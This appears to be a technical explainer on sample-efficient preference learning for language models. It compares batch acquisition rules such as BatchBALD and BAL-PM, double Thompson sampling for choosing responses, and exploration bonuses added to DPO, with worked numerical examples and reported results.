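Suppose an ensemble has eight reward models and the next batch has room for three comparisons. Three candidates compare summaries of the same post, about a landlord who kept a deposit, and in each pair only one summary mentions the deposit. Four models predict with near certainty that raters want it mentioned, and the other four predict with near certainty that raters don't. A post about a wedding and another about a job raise unrelated questions, which divide the models differently.

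| Comparison | Members' predictions | BALD on its own | Information added after landlord pair 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord, pair 1 | Four at 0.95, four at 0.05 | 0.71 bits | |
| Landlord, pair 2 | Same as pair 1 | 0.71 bits | 0.17 bits |
| Landlord, pair 3 | Same as pair 1 | 0.71 bits | 0.17 bits |
| Wedding | Four at 0.9, four at 0.1 | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Job | Four at 0.85, four at 0.15 | 0.39 bits | 0.39 bits |

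Taking the three highest scores fills the batch with landlord pairs. Their scores add up to 2.14 bits, but the three labels together provide only 0.96 bits about which members are right, since the first label makes the other two fairly predictable. Combining one landlord pair with the wedding and job pairs would provide 1.63 bits.

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, found that taking the top BALD scores selects similar points and sometimes does worse than random selection. Their alternative scores the batch as a whole. For $b$ comparisons, with $p_{m,i}$ for member $m$'s prediction on comparison $i$, it is

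$$\text{BatchBALD} = H(y_1,\dots,y_b) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{b} h(p_{m,i}),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of all the labels together. This is the calculation behind the batch totals above. A batch of 320 comparisons has $2^{320}$ possible sets of answers, so the method needs approximations. It adds one comparison at a time and estimates the entropy by sampling.

*Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) points out that BatchBALD can still select similar points where labels are noisy, and attributes this to BatchBALD not separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty well enough. But a second, similar comparison is still useful when one label provides so little information. If the members in the landlord example predicted 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.95 and 0.05, the first label would provide 0.029 bits and the second 0.028. When raters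 often disagree, a few near-duplicates in a batch do little harm, and the waste becomes serious only when there are many.

### How BAL-PM chooses a batch

BAL-PM doesn't calculate the joint information in a batch. It keeps the ordinary BALD score and adds a bonus for prompts in parts of the pool where raters have labeled little. In the main experiments, it worked as follows:

1. A frozen language model with 7 billion parameters processed the pool once, and the researchers stored its features.
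2. An ensemble of small networks learned to predict raters' choices from these features, starting with 320 labels. Melo and colleagues call the networks adapters, but they are heads on top of the backbone, not low-rank adapters. Each has two hidden layers, of 2,048 and 256 units.
3. The ensemble gave every unlabeled comparison a BALD score.
4. The method added the prompt bonus to each score and moved the comparison with the highest total into the batch. It then recalculated the bonuses, but not the BALD scores, and picked the next one until the batch had 320 comparisons.
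5. The researchers revealed the 320 labels and trained the heads again from new random weights.

After 75 rounds, the method had used about 24,000 labels, roughly a quarter of the pool. Because the backbone never changed, a full run took about a day on one graphics processor.

The score for a comparison with prompt $x$ is

$$\text{BALD}(x,y_1,y_2) + \beta\left[\log D(x) - \frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\right].$$

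The part in brackets comes from an estimate of the entropy of the labeled prompts, which is high when they are spread widely and evenly. To calculate the part in brackets, the method draws a sphere around the prompt in feature space, just large enough to reach its 13th nearest neighbor. $D(x)$ is the diameter of that sphere, so it is large for unusual prompts. $n(x)$ is the number of labeled prompts inside the sphere, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. A prompt gets a large bonus if few other prompts are close to it and raters have not yet labeled its neighbors.

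Using the whole pool to set the size of the sphere distinguishes dense clusters of similar posts from sparse regions, because a crowded region gets a small sphere. A simpler estimate that measures distances only among the labeled prompts can't make this distinction with a few hundred labels, because most of the space looks empty. In the extreme case, it keeps selecting exact duplicates. In the experiments, using the whole pool cut the labels needed on Reddit by about 20 percent compared with the simpler estimate, although the two did equally well on news.

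The digamma function rises by 1 with the first labeled neighbor, by 1/2 with the second and by 1/3 with the third. Melo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 and $d$ to 1, so the first labeled neighbor lowers a comparison's score by 0.01 and the second by 0.005. These reductions would not change the order in the landlord example, where the members are very confident. But when half the members predict 0.6 and half predict 0.4, BALD is only 0.02 in natural-log units, and the first labeled neighbor subtracts half of that.

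In the theory behind the estimate, $d$ is the number of dimensions of the feature space, 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter model. With that value, the first labeled neighbor would subtract 0.0000024 points, and crowding would hardly affect the choice. The researchers instead tuned $d$ and found that small values often worked better. The bonus is therefore closer to an adjustable penalty for crowding than to an accurate measure of entropy.

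The bonus also doesn't depend on the responses, so two comparisons of the same post get the same bonus even if the responses differ in accuracy in one pair and in length in the other. The method can therefore skip a second comparison that would have given the ensemble new information.

### A third fewer labels on Reddit

Melo and colleagues kept the split between pool and test data that Gleave and Irving had used. They measured the average likelihood of raters' choices, with five random seeds for each method:

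| Base model | Test data | Labels saved by BAL-PM against random | BALD alone against random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Reddit | 33% | No gain |
| 7 billion parameters | News | 68% | Some gain |
| 70 billion parameters | Reddit | 32% | No gain |
| 140 billion parameters | Reddit | 31% | No gain |

All the training labels came from Reddit, so the 68 percent is the reduction in Reddit labels needed to predict raters' choices between news summaries equally well. Training on a wide range of posts presumably helps most when the test data differ from the training data.

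If random selection uses all 24,000 labels, a saving of 33 percent is about 8,000 labels, or almost 17 weeks of full-time work at five minutes each. The saving is large because the Reddit learning curve is so flat that even a small improvement in prediction takes many labels. Most of the curve lies between losses of about 0.63 and 0.61, which correspond to typical probabilities of 53 and 54 percent for the rater's actual choice, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

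Larger base models predicted raters' choices substantially better, but the proportion of labels saved stayed about the same. So BALD's failure on Reddit doesn't seem to be due to the base model being too small, at least from 7 billion parameters upward.

### What the extra term changed

The pool of about 92,000 comparisons covers only about 14,000 different posts, so each post appears six or seven times on average. About 70 percent of the prompts in BALD's batches were distinct, so a batch of 320 had close to 100 repeats. If all posts were equally common, a random batch would have only three or four repeats. BAL-PM's batches had none for almost the whole run. Over many batches, BAL-PM also covered new posts much faster than random selection, which often repeated posts from earlier batches. BAL-PM still had to repeat some posts eventually, because there were 24,000 labels and only about 14,000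 posts.

The full score did better than either ordinary BALD or the prompt bonus alone. The bonus had the most influence on early choices. Disagreement gained influence as the labeled set covered more of the pool, and by then the ensemble had more data to base it on.

Another version kept the bonus but replaced BALD with total uncertainty. It did much worse on both Reddit and news, which supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that rules based on total uncertainty waste labels on comparisons where neither option is clearly better. Disagreement was therefore useful here even though the heads shared one frozen backbone.

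The researchers also compared BAL-PM with three methods that add randomness to BALD. PowerBALD selects a comparison with BALD score $a$ with probability proportional to $a^\alpha$. *PowerEvaluationBALD* (2021) explains that $\alpha = 0$ gives random selection and a large $\alpha$ selects the highest scores. Melo and colleagues used $\alpha = 8$, so doubling the score makes a comparison 256 times as likely to be drawn. The other two methods, SoftmaxBALD and SoftRankBALD, turn scores or ranks into probabilities in different ways.

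BAL-PM did better than all three on both test sets. As *Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (2021) acknowledges, such methods don't measure the distance between points. They vary a batch only by drawing from further down the ranking, so if a large group of similar comparisons fills the top, many of the draws will still come from that group.

### Tuning and missing tests

The reported saving leaves out the labels used for tuning. Melo and colleagues chose $\beta$, $d$ and the number of neighbors by performance on a validation set of 33,083 labeled comparisons, and used the same set to decide when to stop training the heads. That is more labels than any method was allowed to select, and about four times the 8,000 saved. A new project would have to guess these settings or take them from earlier work. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) argues more generally that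 tuning diversity rules for each dataset isn't feasible when researchers collect the labels only once.

The researchers tuned the three randomized methods on the validation set too, so tuning gave BAL-PM no special advantage over them. But the best setting for SoftmaxBALD was the highest one they tried, so an even higher one might have improved it. They also did not test random selection with a limit of one comparison per post. That rule needs no ensemble and has nothing to tune, and testing it would have shown how much of the saving comes from avoiding repeated posts.

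Melo and colleagues did not train a policy with any of these reward models, so it is unclear whether the small gain in likelihood would lead to better summaries. They warn that BAL-PM depends on the quality of the base model's features. If nonsensical prompts are scattered across feature space, each one looks novel and gets a large bonus. That is probably a minor problem with Reddit posts chosen for summarization, but it could be worse with raw requests from chatbot users.

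### How far redundancy explains the null result

Melo and colleagues describe BALD as equivalent to the acquisition function in the 2022 experiment and present their own BALD result as agreeing with it. But Gleave and Irving selected by the variance of the members' probabilities. The two rules are closely related, and *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) shows that variance is the leading term in a series expansion of BALD. For small disagreements about a comparison, in natural-log units,

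$$\text{BALD} \approx \frac{\text{Variance}}{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}.$$

BALD is therefore about twice the variance when the mean prediction is 0.5 and 2.4 times the variance when it is 0.7. Predictions about noisy preferences mostly stay in the middle of the range, so the two rules would usually give similar rankings. The mistake has little effect on the comparison between the experiments.

The way each experiment picked its candidates matters more. The 2024 experiment used BALD to score the whole pool and took the top 320 comparisons, or about one in 290. Gleave and Irving's 2022 procedure repeatedly drew 16 random comparisons and labeled the one with the highest score. Suppose a group of near-duplicates makes up 1 percent of the pool and has the highest scores. There would be more than 900 of them, so they would fill the entire batch of 320 in the 2024 experiment. A random draw of 16 would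 include at least one of them only 15 percent of the time, so they would account for about 48 of the first 320 labels under the 2022 procedure.

Redundancy is therefore a good explanation for BALD's failure in the 2024 experiment, where BALD alone gave no gain but adding the prompt bonus to the same kind of ensemble gave a saving of a third. It is a weaker explanation for the 2022 result, because small random draws already prevented much of the repetition, though not all of it, and some of the chosen comparisons may still have been redundant.

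Redundancy also can't explain the weak correlation between disagreement and error that Gleave and Irving found with their oracle, because that test involved no selection. The 2024 experiment used a much larger base model and up to six times as many labels, and it measured likelihood instead of accuracy, which may have made a small gain easier to detect. Adding the prompt bonus to the 2022 ensemble, with everything else unchanged, would distinguish between these explanations.

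## Choosing between generated responses with Gemini Nano

BAL-PM could choose only among existing comparisons, each with two fixed summaries. In February 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead generated new responses and used a selection rule to pick which two to compare. With their best rule, double Thompson sampling, about 3,000 labels matched the result of 30,000 labels on randomly chosen pairs, the first reduction of that size for a language model. Choosing the pair on which ensemble members disagreed most also worked well at first, but later fell far behind.

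### How each round worked

Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, wrote the responses and did not change during the experiment. Each round went as follows:

1. The researchers drew 32 prompts at random from Anthropic's dataset of requests to an AI assistant.
2. Gemini Nano generated 100 responses to each prompt.
3. A selection rule picked two of the 100.
4. A simulated rater chose between them.
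5. The 32 new labels went into a buffer that held the latest 3,200, and the reward model trained on random batches from it.

The reward model was a head with two hidden layers of 128 units on Gemini Nano's frozen backbone. To test it, the researchers generated 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts and kept the response with the highest reward for each prompt. The win rate was the average probability that the simulated rater would prefer this response to a single ordinary response from Gemini Nano. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

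This setup avoids much of the redundancy that hurt BALD on summaries. Each batch has one comparison from each of 32 random prompts, so it can't fill up with comparisons of the same post. The selection rule also has more to choose from, since 100 responses form 4,950 pairs.

### How the ensemble kept its disagreement

Two of the four selection rules used an ensemble of ten heads. Every head trained on the same labels, so the random starting weights had to provide the variety. Training minimized

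$$\lambda\,\lVert\theta-\tilde\theta\rVert_2 \;+\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\sum_i -\log\sigma\big(r_m(x_i,y_{w,i})-r_m(x_i,y_{l,i})\big),$$

where $\theta$ contains the weights of all ten heads and $\tilde\theta$ their starting values. The second term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The first pulls each head back toward its own starting point.

Suppose a head has only two weights, one for a response's length and one for whether it cites a source. In every labeled comparison so far, either both responses cited a source or neither did, so the labels give no information about the citation weight. Ordinary regularization would pull that weight toward zero in every member, and citations would stop affecting their scores. With the penalty above, members whose citation weights started at 1.2, −0.7 and 0.3 keep those values. They then disagree about the first pair in which only one response cites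 a source, which is the kind of pair that needs a label. Removing regularization altogether would make the members overfit the labels they have, as *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2018) points out.

Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, analyzed this kind of penalty when all the distributions are normal. They proved that the spread across members is exactly what Bayes' rule requires for weights that the data give no information about. For other weights, the spread is generally too small. With nine labels in the single-weight example given for prior networks, the members' variance would be 0.01 instead of 0.1.

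The random label noise in that example would correct this. *Hypermodels for Exploration* (Dwaracherla, Lu and colleagues, 2020), the source of the penalty, added such noise, but the 2024 loss has none. The 2024 ensemble may therefore have been overconfident about the kinds of responses common in its training data, while its members still disagreed about unfamiliar ones.

The penalty also has to weaken as labels accumulate, or the heads could never move far from their starting points. The researchers made it inversely proportional to the number of labels, so after 320 labels it was a tenth as strong as after the first 32.

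### Four rules for picking two responses

Passive sampling, the baseline, takes two different responses from the language model at random. It is the usual practice in RLHF and does not use the reward model.

Boltzmann selection uses a single reward model and favors responses with high scores. It gives response $y_i$ the probability

$$q_i = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{100}\exp\big(r(x,y_j)/\tau\big)}$$

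and draws two responses without replacement. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly scores affect the choice. If three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent for the first draw. At a temperature of 100, all three have about a one in three chance, which is close to passive sampling. At 0.1, the first has a probability above 99.99 percent, and the rule nearly always compares the two highest-scoring responses.

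Infomax is the variance rule from the Atari experiments, applied to the responses to one prompt:

1. Draw an ensemble member at random 30 times, with repeats allowed.
2. For each draw $m$ and each pair of responses, calculate the probability that the first response wins, $p_m = \sigma\big(r_m(x,y)-r_m(x,y')\big)$.
3. Calculate the variance of these probabilities for each pair.
4. Compare the two responses with the highest variance.

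The pseudocode in the 2024 paper divides one raw score by the sum of the two, which leaves out the exponentials and would not work with negative scores. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), in which the same group returned to infomax, gives the full logistic formula.

Double Thompson sampling looks for two responses that could each be the best one:

1. Draw a member at random and take the response it scores highest.
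2. Draw a member again and take its highest-scoring response.
3. If the two responses are the same, repeat the second step up to 30 times.
4. If they are still the same, pick the second response at random.

The repeated draws give a single dissenting member a lot of influence. If nine members rank one response first and the tenth prefers another, the rule compares those two about 96 percent of the time. When all ten agree on the best response, the rule pairs it with a random one.

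Wu and Liu (2016) developed the rule in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* for problems in which a learner repeatedly compares a fixed set of options and tries to avoid showing bad ones. Their version kept a separate probability distribution for every pair of options, based on how often each had won. That is impossible here because each prompt comes with 100 new responses, so the ensemble has to generalize from other prompts.

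Wu and Liu's version also used confidence bounds to eliminate options that were unlikely to be the best. Without this step, a rule that counts likely victories can keep choosing the wrong option for a long time. In their example, the best option beats every other 50.1 percent of the time, while a second option loses narrowly to the best but always beats the rest, so the rule can keep choosing the second. Dwaracherla and colleagues left out the elimination step, but this example can't arise with their reward models. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an option that usually beats another has the higher score, so it must also do better against every other option.

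### An example in which the rules choose different pairs

Suppose Gemini Nano has written three responses, and an ensemble of two members scores them as follows:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2.5 |
| C | −1 | 1.5 |

The members disagree slightly about whether A or B is best. They both rank C last, but disagree about how bad it is. The score differences give these probabilities:

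| Pair | First response wins, member 1 | First response wins, member 2 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.015 |
| A and C | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.030 |
| B and C | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.012 |

Infomax compares A with C, the pair with the highest variance. Double Thompson sampling compares A with B, because member 1 ranks A first and member 2 ranks B first. It cannot choose C in this example, since no member ranks C first.

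How the uncertainties are related determines which label would help more to identify the best response. If one of these two members is right, comparing A with C is more useful than comparing A with B, because it gives more information about which member to trust, and therefore about A and B too. The chance of correctly picking the better of A and B is 67 percent after comparing A with C, and 62 percent after comparing A with B directly.

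But how bad C is may be unrelated to whether A is better than B. Four equally likely members can represent this by combining each of the two sets of scores for A and B with each of the two scores for C. Infomax still chooses a pair that includes C. That pair has a variance of 0.022, compared with 0.015 for A and B. Labeling the pair with C now raises the chance of picking the better of A and B only from 50 to 53 percent, while comparing A and B directly still raises it to 62 percent.

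*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) had already drawn this distinction between learning rewards accurately everywhere and finding the best behavior. In one of its examples, a robot can take only four steps to collect food and doesn't know which foods its owner likes. Only two routes could be the best. Both include a cherry and neither includes a pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the two foods that distinguish the routes, the apple and the corn, instead of all four.

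Their method first finds the two plausible policies whose difference in value is most uncertain, then asks the question that reveals most about that difference. Double Thompson sampling simplifies this idea by comparing two plausible winners directly, without checking how much the answer will reveal. If the two responses are nearly identical, the label is almost random and the reward model learns very little from it.

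*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) combines the two approaches. Its method always includes the response that currently looks best, and chooses the other response either by a form of Thompson sampling or by how uncertain the result of the comparison would be. It is therefore unlikely to pair two poor responses.

### A tenth of the labels

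All three active rules learned faster than passive sampling. Double Thompson sampling reached the highest win rates. Adding members to its ensemble improved results up to about ten members, after which the gains were marginal. At five minutes per label, the 27,000 labels saved would amount to more than a year of full-time work.

Using fewer labels requires more computing, however. Generating 100 responses for each of 3,000 comparisons produces 300,000 responses, while passive sampling needs only 60,000 for its 30,000 comparisons. The method therefore uses a tenth as many labels but five times as many responses. This is a good tradeoff when people supply the labels, but less clearly so when a language model does.

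Much of the gain over passive sampling probably came from comparing better responses. The final test uses the response with the highest reward among 100, so the reward model has to rank the best few correctly. Less than 1 percent of random pairs contain two responses from the top ten, so only about 270 of the 30,000 passive comparisons would have been between two such responses.

Boltzmann selection also concentrates on high-scoring responses, so it is a better baseline for judging the value of uncertainty. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.0001 to 1,000 and found that low ones worked best. A version that always included the top response and drew only its opponent at random did no better. Double Thompson sampling needed far fewer labels than the best Boltzmann version.

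Boltzmann selection can miss a response that only one member scores highly. Suppose the example had a fourth response, D, which the two members score 0 and 3. Its average is 1.5, below the 2.25 of both A and B, so Boltzmann selection at a low temperature would compare A with B and ignore D. Double Thompson sampling would compare A with D because member 2 ranks D first, and the label could then help show whether D is the best response.

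The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of choosing pairs from the effect of using an ensemble of ten heads. Averaging alone improved the choice of responses in the studies of reward hacking, and the DeepMind experiments didn't include a run with an ensemble and random pairs. But the ensemble predicted single preferences about as well as one network did, and infomax fell behind even though it also used an ensemble. Averaging is therefore unlikely to explain most of the advantage.

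### Why infomax fell behind

Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax uses labels to gain information that doesn't help find the best response. For example, it may keep refining the score of a response that earlier labels have shown to be poor. This would also explain its early success. At the start, the reward model is very uncertain about what raters like, and a comparison with a bad response can also improve its scores for good ones. Later, most of the remaining uncertainty is about small differences between good responses.

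They did not test this explanation directly, for instance by checking how often infomax chose low-scoring responses. The number of training steps may also have played a part. The researchers tried 1, 10 and 100 steps per round and found that infomax benefited from more steps, while the other rules started to overfit, so the best setting for infomax may have been above 100.

The result also depends on how the reward model is tested. The win rate in best-of-100 sampling measures only whether the reward model can find a very good response. Infomax might have done better on a test of accuracy across all kinds of pairs, like Gleave and Irving's. A reward model that also has to recognize harmful or nonsensical responses needs some labels on bad ones. The later paper *ActiveUltraFeedback* got a different result, finding that double Thompson sampling selected strong responses but that the resulting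 comparisons were worse training data than random pairs.

### How the saving might grow

Dwaracherla and colleagues plotted how many labels each rule needed to match double Thompson sampling. The plots suggest that the proportion of labels saved grows with the amount of feedback, though the authors call this evidence inconclusive. They speculate that with billions of labels, efficient exploration could reduce the number needed by several orders of magnitude.

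That extrapolation is uncertain because the win rates in the experiment were leveling off. If passive sampling levels off at a lower win rate than double Thompson sampling, no number of passive labels can make up the difference, and the calculated saving becomes infinite. The saving would then reflect what limits the passive reward model more than the information in each label.

The tenfold reduction in labels might have been smaller if the passive baseline could have reused all 30,000 of its labels, which the experiment did not test. The buffer held only the latest 3,200 labels, so by the end the passive baseline's reward model could no longer train on most of what it had collected, although its weights still reflected earlier training. Each label would have been used about once on average before dropping out with one training step per round, or about ten times with ten steps. Double Thompson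 sampling reached the same win rate with about 3,000 labels, all of which still fitted in the buffer.

Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute the leveling off to the reward model's limited capacity. But when they tried single heads with up to 2,048 units per layer, predictions did not improve substantially. If capacity is the problem, the frozen backbone is a more likely cause than the size of the head. They expect training the backbone as well to improve performance.

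### One prompt on which the model recovered

To illustrate the value of uncertainty, the researchers tracked the reward models' predictions for two responses to one prompt. The simulated rater preferred the first response 57.5 percent of the time. After 40,000 labels, the reward model trained with double Thompson sampling correctly predicted that the first response would win more often, while the one trained with Boltzmann selection still predicted that the second would.

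The double Thompson model had also favored the second response at some points during training. But the upper end of its uncertainty range, two standard deviations above the average prediction, always stayed above 50 percent. Some reward models in the ensemble were therefore likely to favor the first response when the average did not, so the rule could keep choosing comparisons that tested which response was better. With a single reward model and a low temperature, raters rarely see a type of response that the model scores too low, so the mistake can persist.

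The prompt came from the evaluation set, so no one labeled these two responses, and the correction must have come from comparisons on other prompts. The correction was also small: a preference of 57.5 percent corresponds to a score difference of only 0.3 points, and it would take about 170 independent labels on the pair to distinguish it reliably from a toss-up. A single selected prompt can show how recovery works, but not how often it happens or how much of the higher win rate it explains.

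### A simulated rater and an untrained policy

The simulated rater was a reward model built on Gemini Pro, a much larger model than Gemini Nano, and trained on Anthropic's human comparisons. It correctly predicted 75.5 percent of human choices on helpfulness and 74.8 percent on harmlessness. Its labels had realistic noise, which Dwaracherla and colleagues interpret as differences between raters, since one person would probably not keep changing their answer to the same question.

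In other ways, the simulated rater probably made the task easier than it would be with people. Its choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the agents' reward models assumed. The rater and the reward models also both used Gemini language models, so Gemini Nano's features may have been unusually well suited to predicting the rater's preferences. As in the experiments of Coste and colleagues, the same model supplied the labels and judged the final responses, so learning its flaws would have counted as an improvement.

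Tuning also required no human labels. The researchers adjusted the learning rate, the penalty, the number of training steps and a setting that controls the ensemble's diversity. Each choice of settings leads to different comparisons, so tuning with human raters would require new labels for every trial run, whereas a pool-based experiment can reuse the same labels across settings.

The researchers did not train Gemini Nano on the feedback. They picked the best of 100 responses instead of using reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning results depend heavily on tuning. This makes the effect of the selection rule easier to see, but it limits the improvement to responses that Gemini Nano already produces about once in 100 attempts. It also doesn't test the extra risk of reward hacking as training moves a policy away from its starting point.

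The rules also did not choose the prompts, so some labels probably went to prompts for which the reward model could already identify the best response. In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) had proposed choosing both the prompts and the responses. In the theoretical version of their method, the learner picks the prompt with the largest gap between optimistic and pessimistic estimates of the best achievable response. It then compares the response with the highest optimistic estimate to a random one. They adapted this method to DPO and reported improvements of more than 13 percent over baselines when labels were scarce, so there was already evidence before the DeepMind result that active exploration helps language models.

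Adding prompt selection to double Thompson sampling could save more labels, but the 32 prompts with the most uncertainty could easily all be about the same subject. To avoid that, the rule would need something like the prompt bonus in BAL-PM.

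## Training the language model itself to explore

Gemini Nano stayed fixed in the DeepMind experiment, so double Thompson sampling could choose only among responses that the unchanged model produced. If the policy trains on labels as they arrive, uncertainty can also influence what it generates next. To do this, researchers have tried using an ensemble to search the policy's latest responses, adding an optimism bonus to the DPO loss, and training generators to make reward models disagree.

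### SEA: an ensemble and a policy that learn together

In its ideal form, Thompson sampling draws a reward function at random from those that fit the labels and takes the response it ranks highest among all possible texts. Nobody can search all possible texts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, let the policy narrow the search. Their method, SEA, works as follows:

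1. Sample 20 responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Draw one ensemble member at random and take the response it scores highest.
3. For the second response, take the one whose chance of beating the first varies most across the members.
4. Ask the rater which of the two is better.
5. Train the ensemble on random batches of all the labels so far, and train the policy on the new comparisons with DPO.

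The ensemble has 20 heads, each with two hidden layers of 128 units, on a frozen language model with 400 million parameters. As in the DeepMind experiment, a penalty ties each head to its own starting weights. (The published formula subtracts this penalty, which would push the heads away from their starting weights, but that is presumably a misprint.)

Training the policy makes the search more effective. A response that the policy produces once in 1,000 attempts has a 2 percent chance of appearing among 20 samples. If training raises its frequency to once in 20 attempts, the chance rises to 64 percent.

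However, a policy trained only on the rater's labels may stop producing responses that just one or two ensemble members favor, and Thompson sampling depends on trying those responses. After the first 1,000 samples, SEA therefore takes about 30 percent of the policy's training labels from randomly drawn ensemble members instead of the rater. The ensemble itself never trains on these labels.

Liu and colleagues tested SEA on Reddit summaries with Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used Skywork, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, as the simulated rater and gave each run a budget of 50,000 labels. SEA needed a fifth to a half as many labels as online DPO with randomly sampled pairs to reach the same win rates. It also beat the random baseline at every model size, and when either of two alternatives replaced DPO.

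Some of this saving comes from the extra training. The ensemble supplies 30 percent of the labels, so the policy trains on about 1.4 comparisons for every label from the rater. But in tests with the smallest model, active selection beat random pairs even without the ensemble's labels. Liu and colleagues also ran the control that was missing from the DeepMind experiment, an ensemble trained on random pairs. When both versions used their ensemble to pick the best of several responses at the end, the one that had also used it to select comparisons did better. A version with a fixed policy, like DeepMind's, stopped improving once its reward model had converged.

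Like double Thompson sampling, SEA needs fewer labels but more computing. It generates 20 responses for each comparison instead of two, so even with a fifth of the labels it generates at least twice as many responses.

The main simulated rater also made the task easier because it always gave the same answer to the same question. With GPT-4o-mini as the rater, the learning curves were noisier, but SEA still learned fastest and reached the highest win rate.

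### Good comparisons for training and good responses for users

Liu and colleagues distinguish between collecting labels from a chatbot's users and from paid raters. A chatbot that occasionally asks its users to choose between two answers should show them two good ones. Paid raters can also judge a poor answer if the label helps with training.

SEA's rule for choosing the second response is meant for paid raters. In the earlier example, two members scored three responses and agreed that C was the worst, but disagreed about how much worse it was. If SEA draws the first member, it takes A and pairs it with C, because that pair has the higher variance. If it draws the second member, it takes B and pairs it with A. SEA therefore always includes a plausible winner, but the opponent doesn't have to be one.

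The researchers compared this rule with double Thompson sampling and with a rule that simply takes the pair whose score difference varies most across members:

| Rule | Responses shown during training | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | Best | Worst |
| SEA's rule for paid raters | In between | Best |
| Highest variance | Worst | In between |

In the DeepMind experiment, by contrast, double Thompson sampling had clearly beaten selection by variance. The results may differ because DeepMind used the labels only to train a reward model that picked the best of 100 responses, whereas here they also trained a policy through DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that two similarly good responses give DPO only a weak training signal. The new test also used a different rater and only 20 candidates, so it doesn't show which rule is better in general.

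### A bonus for optimism in the DPO loss

Three methods published in May 2024 explore without an ensemble. They rely on the fact that a policy trained with DPO contains an implicit reward model. For any reward function, the policy that maximizes reward minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_0$ satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

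A response therefore has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, added one term. In each round of their method, XPO, the rater compares a response from the current policy with a response $\tilde y$ from the starting policy. The next policy minimizes

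$$-\sum_i \log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i})}{\pi_0(y_{w,i})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i})}{\pi_0(y_{l,i})}\right) \;+\; \alpha\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde y_i),$$

leaving out the prompts for brevity. The first sum is the ordinary DPO loss, which is low when the implicit rewards predict the raters' choices. The second is low when the policy gives little probability to the responses that the starting policy produced. The number $\alpha$ sets its strength, and with $\alpha = 0$ only DPO remains.

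Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The starting policy produces A and B 49.5 percent of the time each and C 1 percent of the time. So far, raters have compared only A with B, and their choices imply that A should be three times as likely as B. Two policies fit these labels equally well:

| | A | B | C | Average log probability of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious policy | 74% | 25% | 1% | −0.85 |
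| Optimistic policy | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% | −1.53 |

The DPO loss is the same for both policies because it depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. The extra term favors the optimistic policy, which will produce C half the time in the next round. If raters prefer C, the method has found a better response. If they don't, the DPO loss will then penalize policies that favor C. The extra term doesn't boost a response that has already lost many comparisons, because making that response likely would raise the DPO loss by more than the extra term would offset.

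Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, show why this counts as optimism. Reward scores have no fixed zero point, so they set the average score of responses from a chosen reference distribution to zero. If that distribution is the starting policy, the highest value that any policy can achieve under the implicit reward is

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

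Lowering the probability of ordinary responses amounts to assuming a reward function under which much better ones exist. When no more labels are available, VPO reverses the sign of the exploration bonus, which makes the policy less likely to produce responses that nobody has judged.

However, the bonus rewards distance from the starting policy rather than uncertainty, and that distance can also grow when the policy abandons rare responses. In the example, if the bonus averaged over everything that the starting policy might produce, it would include C and could push C's probability toward zero instead of raising it. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) shows more broadly that existing bonuses, combined with a penalty for drifting, steer exploration toward responses that the starting policy already favors. The paper proposes a bonus that corrects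 for the starting policy's probabilities, and this bonus outperformed the earlier ones with several language models.

### Gains of one to two points

*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the third method, SELM. It uses nearly the same bonus as XPO but updates the starting policy after every round. In each round, a small preference model ranks one new response against the two already in the dataset, and the best and worst of the three form the training pair.

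Both teams compared their methods with DPO over three rounds of training. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard measure how often a language-model judge prefers a policy's answers to those of a reference model, with a correction for length in the AlpacaEval figures:

| Method and base model | Test | DPO alone | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| XPO, Llama 3 8B | Arena-Hard | 24.9% | 27.2% |
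| SELM, Zephyr 7B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 22.2% | 24.3% |
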